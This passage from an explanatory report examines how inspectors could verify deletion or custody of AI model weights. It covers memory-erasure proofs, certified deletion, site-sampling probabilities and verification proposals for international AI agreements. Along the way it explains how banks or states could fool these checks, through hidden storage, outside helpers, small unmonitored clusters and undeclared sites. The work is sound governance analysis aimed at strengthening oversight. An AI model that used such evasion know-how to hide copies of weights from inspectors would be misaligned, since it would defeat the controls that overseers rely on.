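Returning all the random data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik let the device return a short check value instead. An ordinary hash would be insecure, because the device could compute it as the data arrived, without storing it. They use a keyed check value and take the key from the last few bits of the random data, so the device must store the rest before it can start the calculation. On a small wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took another 28 seconds.

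An inspector could run the same test on a server. Suppose the bank's machine has 30 drives like the one in NIST's example, with 27 TB available to users in total. Filling them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take six hours. If the bank hid the 4-bit version of release 3.1, which is 500 GB, it would have to drop almost 2 per cent of the random data. An inspector who then asked for 460 blocks chosen at random would catch the bank more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

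The proof holds only under three assumptions, and a server strains all of them:

- The inspector knows exactly how much memory the device has. The spare capacity in the bank's 30 drives adds up to 3.7 TB, room for three complete copies of the 8-bit version.
- Nobody has altered the hardware. The bank would probably have to modify its drives to hide files in the spare capacity. Perito and Tsudik say that no purely software-based check can withstand changes to the hardware.
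- The device has no outside help during the test. A bank with a hidden cable could store the random data on another machine and leave the weights where they were.

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, by Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, replaces the third assumption with a time limit. The inspector asks for random blocks one at a time and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. In a second version, the inspector sends only a short seed, from which the device computes the data that fill its memory.

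This method was designed for cheap devices with small memories. On a server, the time limit has to allow for how long the drives take to answer. If a drive may take 0.1 milliseconds, a helper machine with faster memory could supply the answer from up to about 10 km away. The inspector would therefore still have to unplug the server from the network and search the building for other connections.

Even a perfect test covers only one machine, and only after the test starts. The bank could copy the weights to a portable drive the day before the test and still pass.

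### What quantum encryption could certify

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, conclude that no proof of deletion is possible with ordinary data. They compare an encrypted file to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key gives up any chance of seeing what is inside, but someone who returns or deletes an encrypted file may have kept a copy that they can read if the key comes out later.

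Quantum states, unlike ordinary data, can't in general be copied. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender encodes a message in the states of single particles. To delete the message, the recipient measures the particles in a way that destroys the information needed to read it. The measurement produces an ordinary string of bits, which the sender can check.

The scheme covers only data in this special form. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) notes that the sender has to transmit quantum states, and raises the question of whether a sender with only ordinary equipment could do the same. A more basic limit for model weights is that the guarantee holds only if the recipient gets the key after proving deletion. Someone with both the key and the encrypted message could read it first and then produce a convincing proof. A customer who has run release 3.1 has already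 had the readable weights in memory. At best, certified deletion might one day suit an encrypted backup that nobody has decrypted.

### Why no test of a copy can rule out another

An inspector can't tell whether a bank holds a hidden duplicate of a model by querying its declared copy. Suppose two banks have the same declared copy of release 3.1, and the second also has a duplicate on a drive in a safe. The inspector can ask either bank for hashes, random blocks or the model's answers to a million questions. The right response depends only on the request and the declared copy, which making a duplicate doesn't change. Both banks can therefore give identical responses to any number of requests.

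The same argument holds in terms of probability. A piece of evidence *E* changes the odds that a hidden duplicate exists by the factor

P(*E* if there is a duplicate) / P(*E* if there is none).

This factor is exactly 1 for any test of the declared copy, so finding the declared files at the bank in Singapore left the chance of a secret transfer at 5 per cent. Encryption and watermarks don't change this, because the duplicate has the same ones.

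Copying leaves traces in the hardware, since the drive's count of read operations goes up and a terabyte passes through a cable. An inspector who examines these traces is testing the drive and the cable rather than the copy. The traces are also much easier to falsify than a hash, because a bank that controls its own machines can edit a log or replace a drive.

An inspector who wants to know about other copies therefore has to look for evidence elsewhere:

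- Machines may contain files that nobody declared, or processors may be busier than the declared work explains. A signed attestation that the approved software can't export weights also belongs here.
- Network records may show a large transfer to an unknown destination.
- People may know about the duplicate, because somebody made it.

All of this evidence is open to doubt, and its strength depends on how complete it is. Searching every disk the bank owns would show whether any of them held a copy, if the inspector could be sure of having the full list. Proving that no other copy exists therefore requires proving that no other disk exists, which is harder for a portable drive than for a data centre. A copy in use is easier to find than one on a drive in a safe, because running even the 8-bit version of release 3.1 takes at least 13 large processors, along with electricity, cooling and somebody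 to look after them.

### Inspecting a sample of sites

Inspectors who can't visit every site can visit a random selection. Suppose a country declares 200 sites that hold frontier weights, four of them are in breach of an agreement, and inspectors visit 40. If an inspection always detects a breach, they will find at least one with probability

1 − (160 × 159 × 158 × 157) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.59.

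The fraction is the chance that all four breaching sites are among the 160 that nobody visits. Ateniese and colleagues use the same calculation for missing blocks.

| Change to the example | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Inspectors visit 105 sites | 95% |
| They draw a new 40 each year for three years, and the breaches continue | 93% |
| Only one site is in breach | 20% |
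| An inspection detects a breach half the time | 34% |
| An inspection detects a breach one time in ten | 8% |
| Inspectors visit all 200 sites, but the breaches are elsewhere | 0% |

Assuming perfect detection is reasonable for a missing rack of servers but far too optimistic for a hidden copy, so the lower rows are more realistic for weights. Inspectors would probably gain more from better methods at each site than from visiting more sites. If they had a one in ten chance of detecting the breach at each breached site they visited, visiting all 200 sites would find at least one of the four breaches only about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

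Inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared sites, so they cannot find an undeclared site by making more visits. A government that expected inspections would have good reason to keep a forbidden copy at an undeclared site, so finding none at the declared sites may be only weak evidence that the country has none.

### Proposals for international agreements

Two papers have examined how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews. Both assume that a determined government may try to cheat, and *Mechanisms* supposes that it might spend billions of dollars doing so. Both deal mainly with how states train and run models, so their proposals have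 to be adapted to tracking who has copies of a model's weights.

| Method | Readiness, as the papers judged it | What it could reveal about a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites with random inspections and cameras | Technically possible now, but politically difficult | Undeclared files or machines at a declared site |
| Register of AI chips and their owners | Less than a year | Machines that could run a copy |
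| Chips that prove their own location | At least two years, counting from 2024 | Machines that have moved |
| Secure processors fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, about a year to produce and fit | Work that differs from what the site declared |
| Taps and power sensors in data centres | Open to evasion until research makes substantial progress | Unexplained traffic or computing |
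| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Copies that an honest employee knows about |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Inconsistent accounts |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other agreements | Secret sites and plans |

Most of the methods that need no new technology depend on people or physical access. *Mechanisms* says that the vast majority of its approaches need years of research first, although inspectors can often make up for missing technology if governments let them into the buildings. The two-year estimate for location reporting has passed, but Nvidia's optional location software doesn't address the paper's main concern, the theft of a chip's signing key.

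Confining weights to a few sites would make every other method easier. If the country in the example moved its weights from 200 sites to 40, the same 40 visits would cover all of them. *Mechanisms* also proposes limiting the connections out of a group of processors. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast links between its processors and one slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to help train a large model elsewhere. The same limit would slow down theft over the network, though it wouldn't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk. Over a link that carries 1 MB a second, copying out the 4-bit version of release 3.1 would take almost six days, even with no other traffic.

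Monitoring computing clusters is much less useful for tracking copies than for limiting training. Under such monitoring, a site would declare what its chips had done, inspectors would check part of the record, and the site would show that too little chip time remained for anything forbidden. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but someone could run a stolen copy of release 3.1 on 16 chips. That is 0.16 per cent of the capacity of a 10,000-chip cluster, and a power meter would probably not detect it. Monitoring could expose a country that served a stolen model to millions of people, but probably not one whose intelligence service used it quietly.

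Finding secret data centres is also difficult. *Mechanisms* estimates that the world has tens of thousands of data centres and argues that a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers, though detection might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. The paper therefore favours tracking chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. That approach makes sense for monitoring training, but weights can't be tracked from a factory, and the chips needed to run one copy could come from an old stock that nobody registered.

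The papers disagree about how effective whistleblowers would be. *Mechanisms* predicts that whistleblowers and staff interviews will be effective. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready" but say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Their view is more convincing for hidden copies. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. A secret data centre with 100 staff would then have about a 99 per cent chance of being reported that year, but a duplicate known to only two people would have about a 10 per cent chance.

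Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites without the other country's consent, by using informants, hacking and analyzing power grids. But they may not be able to show their evidence without revealing how they got it. A government that bases an accusation on secret sources is also asking other governments to take its word, which verification was supposed to avoid.

Because each method is weak alone, Baker and colleagues propose combining several. They describe six largely independent layers, three based on equipment and three on people. If each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). The three equipment layers would not detect a drive in a safe, though, which raises the chance of a miss to 12.5 per cent (0.5³). That chance would be higher if one loyal group kept the secret from informants, interviewers and spies.

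### What closer inspection costs

Verification can put weights at risk. A tap between processors intercepts the data they exchange, which may include pieces of the model. An inspector who checks a declared task by repeating part of it needs the weights on a machine that both sides trust, which creates another copy to record in the inventory. *Mechanisms* calls for shared facilities of this kind but says they are hard to arrange between rivals. If every inspection gave the visitors a chance to read the weights, and one in 1,000 led to a leak, forty inspections a year would carry about a 4 per cent annual risk of creating the kind of undeclared copy that inspectors look for.

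Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, having both sides vet any monitoring device, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The last safeguard matters most for equipment that can also switch chips off. Interviews are also risky because a government could use lie-detection technology against its own dissidents.

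An inspector can gather much of the useful evidence without access to the weights, by sending a random challenge and receiving a short proof, counting disks, comparing serial numbers and interviewing staff. These checks should be acceptable to a bank, and a developer can write them into a licence today. Taps, repeated computations and permanent cameras are much more intrusive and still can't find an idle copy. They are easier to justify for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon than for one that answers customers' questions, and even then only at the few sites that hold it.
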